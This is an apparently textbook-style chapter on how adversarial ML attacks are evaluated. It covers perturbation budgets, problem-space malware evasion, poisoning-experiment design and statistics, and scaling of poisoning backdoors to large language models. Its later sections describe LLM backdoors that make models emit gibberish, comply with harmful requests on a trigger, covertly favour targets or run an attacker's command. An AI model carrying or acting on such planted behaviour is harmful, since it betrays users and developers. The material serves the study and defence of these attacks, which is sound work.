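Researchers commonly use budgets in this range. Results at only the smallest budget would favor the first model, and results at only one of the others would favor the second. Testing a few more budgets does not fully solve the problem. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two sets of budgets with none in common, one can construct data and two classifiers such that one classifier wins at every budget in the first set and the other wins at every budget in the second. They also checked 22 papers on robustness from three leading conferences and found that 12 gave results for a single budget.

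Rankings still depend on the budget. Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models under the standard set of attacks at ten Euclidean-length budgets, and 17 of the models moved by at least five places. One model led another by 70.3% to 58.9% at the usual budget of 0.5 but fell behind it at larger ones. Ranks can exaggerate such changes, since models with nearly equal scores swap places easily. When the budget instead limited the change to each colour value, they found only one pair of models whose order reversed solely beyond the usual budget.

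### Attacks that a real object can carry

An attacker can set each pixel of a digital image separately, but a malware writer has less freedom. The malware detector Drebin turns an app into a list of features, such as the permissions it requests and the web addresses it contains. A tester can edit this list directly, but a real attacker must build a working app that produces the edited list. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls editing the list a feature-space attack and modifying the app a problem-space attack.

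Let φ be the procedure that turns an object z into its features x. In feature space, the attacker looks for a change δ that makes the classifier err on x + δ. In problem space, the attacker applies a transformation T to the object and obtains

φ(T(z)) = x + δ + η

where η stands for side effects. Adding one function call to an app, for instance, may also require parameters and imported code that the detector counts as further features. These can push the score in either direction, and the attacker usually cannot calculate them in advance.

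Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for a realisable attack. The attacker must be able to make the change, the altered object must still work as intended, it must look plausible to a human inspector, and the change must survive routine processing such as the removal of unused code. *REPLICANT* (2026), a study of malware evasion, still uses these criteria.

They also prove that a problem-space attack exists only if a feature-space attack exists within the limits that real objects impose. The converse holds if the attacker can produce every permitted change in features exactly, as with the pixels of a digital image, but it may fail for malware. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that there may be no working variants that evade a given detector. In *Tarallo* (2025), an experiment on detectors that monitor the behaviour of Windows programs, the constraints of real programs made attacks somewhat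 less effective.

These results suggest that feature-space tests underestimate a classifier's security, but Pierazzi and colleagues found a case where limiting the number of changed features made a classifier look safer than it was. They trained Drebin and a hardened version, Sec-SVM, on about two thirds of a collection of some 170,000 Android apps, and took the malware for their attack from the rest. Sec-SVM spreads its weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features to evade it. Its designers had measured the attacker's effort by the size of the change in features. Pierazzi and colleagues instead transplanted code from harmless apps into malicious ones, ensuring that the added code never ran. Evading Sec-SVM did take more feature changes than evading ordinary Drebin, but one piece of transplanted code can add many features, and the apps that evaded the two classifiers differed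 little in size and similar measures. The attack succeeded on every app that the transplanting software processed without an error, and modifying an app's code usually took less than 100 seconds.

The perfect success rate leaves out the apps on which the software failed. Pierazzi and colleagues checked the altered apps by installing them on an emulator and starting them, which does not establish that the malicious part still works. Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), in *DroidBreaker*, argue that such checks have led researchers to overestimate the success of attacks on Android detectors. They rate the share of working apps from the transplanting attack as low. Their own test runs the original and the altered app and compares the execution logs and the system functions that each one calls. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, so even with this test, "still works"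 can only mean that the app passed a particular set of tests. Scano and colleagues' own attack, which had to pass the stricter test, still evaded four detectors at high rates and roughly halved the number of detections by commercial scanners.

### What convenient limits gain and lose

Most research on images limits the attacker to small pixel changes. Researchers who use the same limit search the same set of changes, so their results are comparable, and the worst case is at least well defined. A small change also presumably leaves the correct label unchanged, so testers don't need people to relabel every altered image.

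Carlini and colleagues concede that this threat model is highly limited and does not match real threats well. An attacker who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter may have no reason to keep the change small, and could rotate or crop the picture instead. Carlini and colleagues still defend the threat model because a model that fails on small changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic threat models too, even though resistance to small changes does not imply resistance to realistic attacks. This argument is convincing where the attacker can make any small change, but much weaker for malware, where the change that fools the model may not leave a working program.

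The usual limits are also partly habit, and Risse and colleagues could find no stated reasons for them. How models rank can also depend on how distance is measured. Scionis and colleagues compared 20 CIFAR-10 models over whole curves. The model that ranked first when they limited the change to each colour value ranked sixteenth when they limited the Euclidean length of the change.

A convenient assumption can also make the attacker too strong. Biggio and colleagues tested a login system that combines face and fingerprint scores from 517 people. They gave the impostor the real user's score, as if the copy were perfect, instead of making fake fingerprints. At a setting that normally accepts one impostor in 1,000, the system accepted 10% of impostors with a perfect copy of the face and about 70% with a perfect copy of the fingerprint. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption may be too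 pessimistic. If near-perfect copies are feasible, the experiment still refutes the common belief that an impostor must fake both traits.

Unrealistic attacks can be useful for training a model even where they are a poor test of it. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) covers text classification, malware detection and the detection of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. Training on unrealistic attacks that take little compute protected models against realistic ones, but only under specific conditions, so developers who train this way still need to test their models with realistic attacks.

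## Designing an experiment with poisoned training data

A tester can try a test-time attack thousands of times on one trained image classifier. Poisoning changes the model itself, so the tester must train a new model on the poisoned data to test each attack. If the attacker wants one particular photograph misclassified, a complete training run produces only one yes-or-no result. With so few results, the choice of what to compare, what to record and how often to repeat the experiment matters more than in other tests.

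### A spam filter with and without poison

One early experiment needed little computation because its learning algorithm mostly counts words. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, poisoned the training data of SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes scores each word by how many spam and legitimate training messages contain it. It then combines the scores of the most indicative words in a new message and labels the message legitimate, spam or unsure.

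The simulated attacker made a causative attack on availability, sending spam full of ordinary words so that the filter would block legitimate mail and the user would stop using the filter. The attacker could write the body of a message but had little control over its headers, and could not get any message labelled as legitimate.

Nelson and colleagues drew 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection of 92,189. They trained a control filter on clean mail and compared it with filters whose training mail included between 0.1% and 10% attack messages. They tested every filter on messages left out of training, using ten-fold cross-validation. A filter trained with 101 attack messages, or 1% of the training set, misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

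Nelson's 2010 doctoral dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, compares four versions of the attack at the same 1% share.

| Words in the attack messages | Legitimate mail misclassified |
|---|---|
| Every possible word (simulated, since no real message could hold them all) | 96% |
| The 90,000 most common words in a collection of online discussions | 37% |
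| The 25,000 most common words in that collection | 19% |
| An English dictionary of 98,568 words | 18% |

The outcome varies fivefold for the same number of attack messages, so a result for "1% poison" holds only for the kind of poison tested. The percentage also understates how much text the attacker added. At 2% of the messages, the dictionary attack contained seven times as many words as all the original mail.

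The control shows how much legitimate mail the filter would have lost without the poison. In tests on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, Barreno and colleagues found that a filter trained on clean data passed 97% of legitimate mail, while one trained with 1% poison made from the discussion words passed 47%.

Nelson notes that SpamBayes produces the same filter whatever the order of the training messages, so the results vary only with the choice of messages. That variation was small compared with the effect of the attacks.

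### Why neural networks need more runs

A program that trains a neural network sets the initial parameters at random, shuffles the examples, and usually augments the data by cropping or flipping images at random. The same poisoned data may therefore work in one run and fail in the next, as Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) point out in *Witches' Brew*. The result also depends on the attacker's aim, because some images are easier to get misclassified than others and some pairs of classes are easier to confuse. Earlier researchers often tested a few chosen pairs, such as birds and dogs, which risked misjudging the overall success rate.

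Making the poison can take more computation than training on it. In the attack that Geiping and colleagues study, the attacker picks a target image and computes small changes to training images of another class. The changed images keep their correct labels, but a model trained on them tends to put the target in their class. An earlier method, MetaPoison, needed as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training data to poison one data set. Geiping and colleagues trained each of their models on poisoned data for only 40 passes. Their own method of making the poison takes about as long as one pass, so they could repeat the experiment on many targets.

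### Controls and outcomes

A control model should differ from the poisoned model only in the poison. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested training data that covertly makes a language model favour a chosen person, country or religion. The data consisted of unusually brief answers to ordinary requests, and training on brief answers might itself change what a model says. The researchers therefore trained control models on equally brief answers to the same requests, produced in the same way but without the poison. When asked to name favourites, the control models hardly ever named the target, so training on brief answers did not explain the poisoned models' preference.

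The control also shows how often the attacker's outcome happens by accident. A ten-class classifier with 92% accuracy gets 8% of images wrong. If it spreads its mistakes evenly over the nine wrong classes, it puts a random image into any particular wrong class about 0.9% of the time. A poisoning attack that succeeds in 1% of runs may therefore have had no effect.

Attackers have different goals, and each goal needs its own measure.

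| Outcome | What the tester measures | What the control supplies |
|---|---|---|
| General damage | Errors on ordinary test inputs | The clean model's errors on the same inputs |
| Targeted error | Share of runs in which the chosen input gets the attacker's class | How often clean models give it that class |
| Backdoor success | Share of inputs with the trigger that get the attacker's class | The clean model's answers to inputs with the trigger |
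| Precision | Accuracy on clean inputs, and on inputs with something that resembles the trigger | The clean model's accuracy on both |

Poisoning attacks can differ in how much they reduce accuracy. In a small study, *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) trained simple classifiers on 8,000 images of handwritten digits. When they gave 20% of the images random wrong labels, one classifier's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 83.0%. When they instead used 20% of the images to plant a backdoor, the same classifier's accuracy was 89.8%, but it put 98.8% of the images with the trigger into the attacker's class.

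Khan and Abusaqer ran each condition with one fixed random seed, the number that determines all the chance events in a run, so they could not measure how much results vary between runs. On images of clothing, one classifier lost 6.6 points of accuracy with 10% wrong labels and 6.0 points with 20%. More wrong labels are unlikely to help, so this difference is probably due to chance. The difference between 83.0% and 89.8% on digits is much larger, and the same pattern appeared in most of their other comparisons.

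The tester must also decide in advance what counts as success. Geiping and colleagues count a run as a success only if the model assigns the target to the attacker's class, not if it misclassifies the target in some other way. They also uploaded one poisoned data set to a commercial service that trains image classifiers and had it train five models. The attacker's class was the top answer for the target in one model and among the top five answers in all five, so the success rate was 20% counting only top answers and 100% counting the top five.

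Clean accuracy is the first check on a targeted attack's precision, and it hardly changes when the attack succeeds. In the main experiments of Geiping and colleagues, poisoning lowered it by about 0.1 percentage points. Some defences lower it much more. Adding enough random noise during training to bring the attack's success rate below 15% lowered clean accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

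Testing inputs that resemble the trigger shows how narrowly the model learned the planted behaviour. Draganov and colleagues planted a backdoor meant to make a model favour a religion only when a question mentioned a certain American president. They asked the same 50 questions without a trigger, with an unrelated topic such as jazz, with a mention of the United States, and with the president's name. The name had the strongest effect, but mentioning the United States also had a stronger effect than the unrelated topics. Users could set off such a backdoor by accident, which would spread the harm more widely and make the backdoor more likely to be discovered.

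### Four attacks outside their original settings

By 2021, researchers had published poisoning attacks on image classifiers with success rates around 90%, but had measured them under different conditions. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues compared four of these attacks in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021). In two, feature collision and convex polytope, the attacker wants one particular image misclassified. The other two, the clean-label and hidden-trigger backdoors, work on any image of a class once the attacker adds a small patch to it.

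The original experiments differed in network design, the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters) and the use of data augmentation. Some researchers trained the whole network on poisoned data, while others adapted a network already trained on clean data. They also made different assumptions about what the attacker knew of the model and how far a poisoned image could differ from the original. The tightest limits on the change to each colour value ranged from 8 to 25.5 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, and feature collision had no fixed limit.

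Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated each original test as closely as they could, then changed one setting at a time. They generally ran 100 trials, each with a randomly chosen model, target, class and set of images to poison. The table shows the share of successful trials.

| Setting | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the original work | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
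| Data augmentation and the most common optimiser | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| A widely used network design, ResNet-18 | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Colour values changed by at most 8 steps | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Clean pre-training on a different data set | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Attacker does not know the network design | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |

The convex polytope attack already used ResNet-18, and the original test of the clean-label backdoor already hid the network's design from the attacker, so those two figures did not change. The 12% comes from the paper's appendix, while its main text gives 19%. With either figure, choices that developers make for reasons unrelated to security sharply reduced most of the success rates. The effect also varied by attack, so a tester who changed only the pre-training data would have judged convex polytope highly dangerous and the clean-label backdoor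 harmless, but would have reached the opposite conclusion by only hiding the network's design.

Two more of their checks concern the choice of target. When they flipped the target image left to right before testing, feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time and convex polytope 40%. An attacker who wants a real car misclassified cannot know which picture of it the system will receive, so the success rate for one fixed photograph overstates this threat. They also say that success depends heavily on the pair of classes. Their figures support this for feature collision, which succeeded in 80% of trials on one pair from the original work and 92% on random pairs. The difference for convex polytope, 83% against 88%, is small enough to be due to chance in 100 trials.

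Schwarzschild and colleagues then tested six attacks under common rules. Every attack had the same targets, number of poisoned images and limit of 8 steps. In one test, developers adapted a pre-trained network to 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. When the attacker knew that network, the success rates of five attacks ranged from 5% to 85%. When the attacker knew only a network of a different design, each of the five succeeded in less than 10% of trials. When developers trained a whole network from scratch on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned, the same five attacks each succeeded in less than 3% of trials, close to the rate that accidental errors could produce. The sixth attack, from Geiping and colleagues, succeeded in 26%.

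These figures come from particular attacks on small image classifiers and are not an upper limit on what poisoning can achieve. On the same from-scratch test, Geiping and colleagues reached 41% by making the poison with six networks of three designs instead of one.

### How much poison

To plot a security evaluation curve for poisoning, testers vary the amount of poison, usually stated as a share of the training data. To test whether the share alone is enough, Schwarzschild and colleagues held it at 1% while enlarging the training set from 500 images to 50,000. The success rate of the convex polytope attack fell from 100% to 26%, while the clean-label backdoor attack's rose from 6% to 92%. Two attacks tested at 1% on training sets of different sizes are therefore not comparable. Reports need to give both the number and the share of poisoned examples, and for text, the number of words. Researchers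 still dispute whether the number or the share matters more for language models.

The range of poisoning amounts tested should also include amounts that a real attacker could supply. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and counted how many of the first 100 results came from each source. The largest source supplied between 5 and 14 images, depending on the class. In a collection with 1,000 equally large classes, an attacker who poisons 10% of one class controls 0.01% of the data, far less than in most experiments.

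### How many runs are enough

Suppose that one attack succeeds in 30% of training runs and another in 50%, and a tester wants to show that they differ. With n runs of each, the standard error of the difference between the two measured rates is

√((0.3 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5) / n) = √(0.46 / n)

With 10 runs each, this is 21 percentage points, slightly more than the difference itself. By the usual standard, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of such a result, the tester needs a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors, because the measured difference will fall more than 0.84 standard errors below the true one only 20% of the time. Setting 0.2 = 2.8 × √(0.46 / n) gives

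n = 0.46 × (2.8 / 0.2)² ≈ 90

so the comparison takes about 180 training runs.

| Runs of each attack | Chance of a significant difference |
|---|---|
| 10 | 15% |
| 30 | 37% |
| 50 | 55% |
| 100 | 84% |

According to Schwarzschild and colleagues, the original experiments on feature collision and convex polytope used 30 and 50 trials respectively, and the one on the hidden-trigger backdoor used ten for CIFAR-10. For their own experiments, they chose 100 trials to balance precision against the resources required. They could run only 25 when training from scratch on a larger image collection. The two best attacks succeeded in 11 (44%) and 8 (32%) of those trials, a difference too small to rank them.

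The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, which is not true of runs that share a target, because attacks on an easy target tend to succeed every time. To account for this, Geiping and colleagues randomly draw ten cases, each with its own target image, pair of classes and images to poison. For each case, they make one poisoned data set and train eight new networks on it for CIFAR-10, or one for the much larger ImageNet collection. They then average the results within each case and calculate the standard error from the ten averages.

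In one of their results, the success rate over 80 runs was 32.5%, with a standard error of 12.3 points. If the runs had been independent, the standard error would have been √(0.325 × 0.675 / 80), or 5.2 points. The same formula gives 12.3 points for about 15 runs, so the 80 runs were only as informative as about 15 independent ones. This estimate is rough because it rests on ten cases. If the same held in the example above, a tester with eight runs per target would need nearly 1,000 runs instead of 180. Extra computation is usually better used on new targets than on retraining for old ones, unless making the poison itself takes a lot of computation.

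Comparisons are more precise if the tester gives every attack the same random cases, because an unusually easy set of targets then helps all of them. Both groups do this. Geiping and colleagues also tuned their method on one set of cases and evaluated it on another, which prevents an attack from looking good only because its designers fitted it to the test. For the same reason, they encourage later researchers to draw new cases, and to draw more than ten if they have the computing power.

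### Testing a filter against poison made to pass it

Developers may try to filter out poisoned examples before training. Counting how many known poisoned examples such a filter removes is not a sufficient test, because an attacker who knows the filter will send something else. In an early example, Barreno and colleagues tested a defence for SpamBayes that trains small spam filters with and without each new message, and rejects the message if including it makes the spam filter noticeably worse on a set of quiz messages. The defence rejected every attack message that was full of ordinary words, along with about 3% of harmless training mail.

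Barreno and colleagues then tried an attack meant to block one particular future message, such as a competitor's bid. The attack messages contained words the attacker expected to find in the target message. The defence removed 7% of the attack messages when the attacker had guessed a tenth of the words, and 25% when the attacker had guessed them all. The damage did not show up on the quiz messages, probably because they had little in common with the target. Even with the defence, 79% of the target messages were classified as spam or unsure when the attacker knew all the words. Testing only the broad attack would have missed this weakness, because the defence looked perfect against that attack.

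The attacker in that experiment did not try to get past the defence. An attacker who does try looks for the most damaging poison that the filter will accept. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), Koh, Steinhardt and Liang showed that such attacks work against simple classifiers. A tester therefore has to run the same search as part of an adaptive attack, which is an attack designed against the particular defence.

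Ordinary training practices can also look like defences until the attacker adapts to them. The attack succeeded 100% of the time when the developers did not crop or flip their training images. The rate fell to the 32.5% given above when they did so at random and the attacker had not allowed for it, then rose to 91% when Geiping and colleagues simulated these changes while making the poison. They also tried a filter that removes the images whose internal representation in the network is most unusual. On average, 248 of the 500 images it removed were poisoned, compared with 200 for a random choice.

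In *Phantom Transfer*, a recent test of this kind for language models, Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences that act on the training data. Some used only information that a real defender might have, while others were given unrealistic help, such as a full description of the attack and its target. To check that the defences could work, the researchers first tried several of them on older attacks. Language models that were given a full description of the attack and judged each example separately removed every poisoned example from four data sets poisoned by those attacks. As a control, the researchers also trained models on the new poisoned data after deleting a random 10% of it, to separate the effect of a filter from the effect of having less data.

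On the new data, the judges and a word-frequency filter each removed at most 6% of the poisoned examples, about the same as the share of clean examples they removed. The success rate is the share of 50 questions about favourites that the model answered with the target. For GPT-4.1 Mini, a smaller OpenAI model, it ranged from 36% to 78% across the four targets after random deletion, and from 32% to 68% after filtering by the fully informed judge.

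Rewriting every answer with another model worked better. It reduced the attack's success rate from 78% to 24% for one target and from 66% to 32% for another. These drops are larger than the "marginal reductions" that Draganov and colleagues describe, but both rates were still well above those of the control models. For a third target, the rate rose from 36% to 52%, but each model was asked 50 questions, so this could be chance. A classifier trained on examples of the actual poison stopped the attack completely for one target and failed for the other three.

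These results show that a defender who knows how an attack works cannot always filter it out. They are a poor guide to how often a real attacker would succeed, because in most experiments every training example was poisoned, and in a separate test the effect weakened as the poisoned share fell. The researchers also could not do enough training runs to test each result for significance, so they pooled runs across models and targets. The individual percentages therefore mostly describe single trained models, and the finding that the attack survives filtering is better supported than any ranking of the defences.

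## Extrapolating poisoning results to large language models

Researchers can train a small image classifier a hundred times to measure one poisoning attack. Doing this with the largest language models would cost too much, so they poison smaller ones and extrapolate. Their forecast depends on whether they expect the share of the training data that an attacker must poison, or the number of poisoned documents, to stay constant as models grow.

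Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a large collection of text. In post-training, developers teach it to follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and, for agents, use tools. Larger models are pretrained on more text, and a common rule is 20 tokens per parameter. They are therefore harder to poison if the attacker has to poison a fixed share of the text, because that share contains more documents. But if a fixed number of documents is enough, larger models are easier to poison, because a larger collection gives the attacker more places to put them.

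### Seventy-two poisoned models

Earlier experiments on pretraining had assumed that a fixed share of the training data is poisoned, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used 20 tokens per parameter, so the training sets ranged from 12 billion to 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that amount of text. For each of the eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the training data. They ran each set-up with three random seeds, which produced 72 models.

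The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how hard a text is to predict:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(tᵢ))

Here T is the number of tokens and p(tᵢ) is the probability a language model assigns to token i given the tokens before it. If the model assigns every token a probability of 1/50, the text has a perplexity of 50. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, the point at which they saw the text noticeably degrade.

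The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. The backdoor appeared at similar stages of training in all the models, especially with 500 documents.

Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. That is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training set and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Poisoning 0.1% of the largest model's set would have required 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents.

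Suppose a tester had trained only the 600-million-parameter model and found that 250 documents were enough. The table shows what the tester would predict for larger training sets under each assumption. The last row is for a hypothetical larger model.

| Training set | Documents needed if the share stays at 0.0035% | Documents needed if the number stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 250 | 250 |
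| 260 billion tokens | 5,400 | 250 |
| 15 trillion tokens | 312,500 | 250 |

The experiment clearly contradicts the idea that an attacker must poison a constant share of the training data, but it doesn't establish that the required number of documents is exactly constant. Souly and colleagues tested only three amounts, so the required number could have risen from just over 100 for the smallest model to 250 for the largest. The training set grew about 22-fold over that range, so the results are consistent with the required number growing as fast as the 0.3 power of the training set's size. If that trend continued to 15 trillion tokens, an attacker would need about 840 documents, still far fewer than the 312,500 that a constant share would require.

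Larger models also tend to learn from fewer examples. The number of poisoned examples needed might therefore stay constant because better learning offsets the dilution by clean text. The runs with half and twice the usual text help separate these two effects because they vary the clean data fourfold at a fixed model size. The attack was about equally effective in those runs too, but a forecast has to cover a much wider range.

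### Rate, density and order

To study other factors without repeating full training runs, Souly and colleagues resumed the training of Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model whose developers had published saved copies from many stages of training. They planted a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. When they varied the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 5%, the backdoor's success rate depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

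The density of poison in each batch mattered somewhat. Training adjusts the model's parameters once per batch, which was 1,024 examples in this experiment. When the researchers put more poisoned examples in each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned data, and denser batches provide fewer adjustments for the same number of poisoned examples. A real attacker's documents would rarely land in the same batch, so density is probably a minor concern for pretraining.

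Souly and colleagues also tested whether the timing of the poison matters. They took copies of Pythia from about a quarter of the way through training, halfway through and almost at the end, and trained each on batches of only poisoned examples. With the same learning rate (the size of each adjustment), all three copies learned the backdoor after four batches. Four batches contain about 4,100 poisoned examples, compared with 250 poisoned documents in the main experiment. The number of poisoned examples needed is therefore roughly constant only for a given behaviour and training procedure.

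The fine-tuning experiments support this. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, and Souly and colleagues used it to plant the same German backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The attack needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time, whether the data set had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In a separate test on 1,000 examples, raising the learning rate 16-fold cut the required number from 90 to 20. The learning rate, which developers choose for other reasons, therefore had a larger effect than a hundredfold change in the amount of clean data.

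They found a similarly weak effect of clean data when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. But for every poisoned example, they added one refusal of a harmful request without the trigger, and the remaining data was harmless instructions. Poisoned examples therefore always made up half of the harmful requests, whatever their share of the whole data set. In the German runs, poisoned examples were not paired with refusals in this way, so those runs are better evidence that clean data has little effect.

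Souly and colleagues fitted formulas to these results. For Llama, the success rate was approximately

0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the data set and β is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, increasing n from 1,000 to 100,000 adds only three or four to the β needed for a given success rate. In general, β grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of n, which is why the paper's title has "near-constant". The researchers caution that many other formulas fit equally well and that small changes to the data would lead to different ones, so this formula isn't a safe basis for a forecast at much larger n.

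### Loss of general quality

Poison can also make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured this effect by pretraining models with 135 million to 1.29 billion parameters on text mixed with either gibberish or unprompted switches into French. They paired each poisoned model with a clean one that had the same design, amount of training and schedule, and tested both on clean text. Their outcome was the relative increase in perplexity,

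Δ(ε) = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

where ε is the share of training tokens that are poisoned. The results roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ C εᵃ.

The exponent a determines what a tester predicts for a lower poisoning rate. Suppose poisoning 1% of the tokens raises perplexity by 1%, and the tester wants to know the effect of poisoning 0.01%. The predicted increase is 0.0001% with an exponent of 2 and 0.1%, a thousand times as much, with an exponent of 0.5. In the experiments, the exponent was usually not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. According to Halder and colleagues, it started near 1 in all the models, then fell during training in the smaller ones and rose in the larger ones. A tester who fits the exponent on small or briefly trained models may therefore mispredict the effect on a large one.

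A fractional exponent is surprising in theory. Training on mixed data minimises (1 − ε)L + εM, where L is the average loss on clean data and M the average loss on poison. If both losses are smooth, a small ε moves the best parameters by a distance proportional to ε. The clean loss is flat at its minimum, so it rises with the square of that distance, and the exponent should be 2.

Halder and colleagues show how rare, extreme data can change this. In a simple regression model, they clip extreme values at a level τ. Clipping removes some of the clean signal, which causes an error proportional to τ^(−β), but it also limits the error from the poison, which is proportional to ετ^γ. Here β and γ are positive constants, and β is smaller when extreme values are more common. The best τ balances the two errors, making each proportional to ε^(β/(β+γ)). The squared error therefore has an exponent of 2β/(β+γ),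 which need not be a whole number. This result assumes plenty of data for each parameter. In one case they solved, the exponent was 1 with plentiful data and 0.5 when data was scarce relative to the number of parameters. They acknowledge that applying the theory to language models depends on assumptions that nobody has yet established.

This power law in the share of poison is compatible with the constant number of documents because the two experiments measure different harms. A backdoor changes the model's response to a trigger that hardly ever occurs in clean text, so adding clean text adds few examples that contradict the backdoor. This probably explains why dilution has so little effect. General quality depends on predictions about ordinary text, which clean and poisoned examples both influence, and ε is the weight of the poison in the training loss. A backdoor can therefore work at a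 poisoning rate too low to affect general quality measurably. Souly and colleagues found that a poisoned copy of Pythia scored within one percentage point of the original on all the standard tests they ran on both.

### More complex behaviours

The researchers could conveniently measure gibberish and German outputs during pretraining, but many backdoors that an attacker would want are harder to test at that stage. A model that has only been pretrained will continue a harmful text whether or not it sees a trigger, so testers must teach it to refuse before they can look for a backdoor that disables refusals. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that the gibberish result does not prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. Souly and colleagues also left open whether more complex behaviours require more poison.

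In October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reported a much harder test. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then turned them into agents through three stages of clean post-training. The backdoor was meant to make the finished agent run an attacker's command. They counted an attack on a prompt as successful if the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 attempts, since a deployed agent may encounter the trigger many times.

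With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was zero in all five set-ups tested, which included all three model sizes. With 2,500 documents, the highest rate in a finished agent was 1.4%. Document length doesn't explain these low rates. The documents were only about 200 tokens each, so 250 of them held about an eighth as much text as the 250 in the gibberish experiment. But 2,500 of them held about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that were enough to plant the gibberish backdoor.

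The number of poisoned documents alone did not determine the outcome either. With 50,000 documents and a rare string as the trigger, the success rate was 20.8% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but 0.8% for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. Each figure comes from one training run, and runs varied widely. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, three runs of the larger model with the same kind of trigger ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%, so these results can't establish whether dilution caused the difference. The wording of the poison also had a large effect. With a trigger made of ordinary text and 0.1% poison, the average success rate on the largest model was 92.7% when the documents were written one way and 3.2% when they were written another way.

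In fine-tuning experiments, the number of poisoned examples needed also differs between behaviours. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) trained models to begin their answers to harmful requests with "Sure" when a trigger was present. About 50 poisoned examples were enough for data sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) taught an agent to add a hidden action to its normal work. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately, and counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of the requests with the trigger. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples met this standard, even when poison made up 49% of the data. Success became common from about 1,000 poisoned examples.

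Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. They varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, from 795 to 3,181 examples, so their experiment tests dilution less strongly than the GPT-3.5 experiment, which covered a hundredfold range. Near the threshold, chance had a large effect. Four runs with the same data had success rates from 23% to 99.7%, although their final training losses were almost identical.

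The share of poisoned examples did matter for keeping the backdoor hidden. When clean examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of the 36 backdoored models performed the hidden action on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. A tester who measured only success on triggered requests would have missed this effect.

### Survival through later training

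An attacker who poisons pretraining data also needs the backdoor to survive everything the developers do afterwards. When Souly and colleagues continued training poisoned copies of Pythia on clean text, the attack's success rate fell slowly. The success rates of three backdoors all started near 100% but declined at different speeds, depending on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the data. In the Llama experiments, further fine-tuning on 100,000 clean examples reduced the success rate to almost zero.

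They also simulated the part of post-training that teaches a model to behave well. Since German output stood in for misbehaviour, they trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English. A hundred such examples brought the attack's success rate below 30% in GPT-3.5, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. This test favoured the defender because the examples directly opposed the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 gibberish models through post-training, so the result for 250 documents describes models at a stage users normally never see.

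In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, clean post-training left the backdoor largely intact. With 0.1% poison and the ordinary-text trigger, the largest model's average success rate was 92.0% after the first stage of post-training and 92.7% after the last. It was only 30.2% straight after pretraining, when the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. Testing the model only at that point would have badly underestimated the danger.

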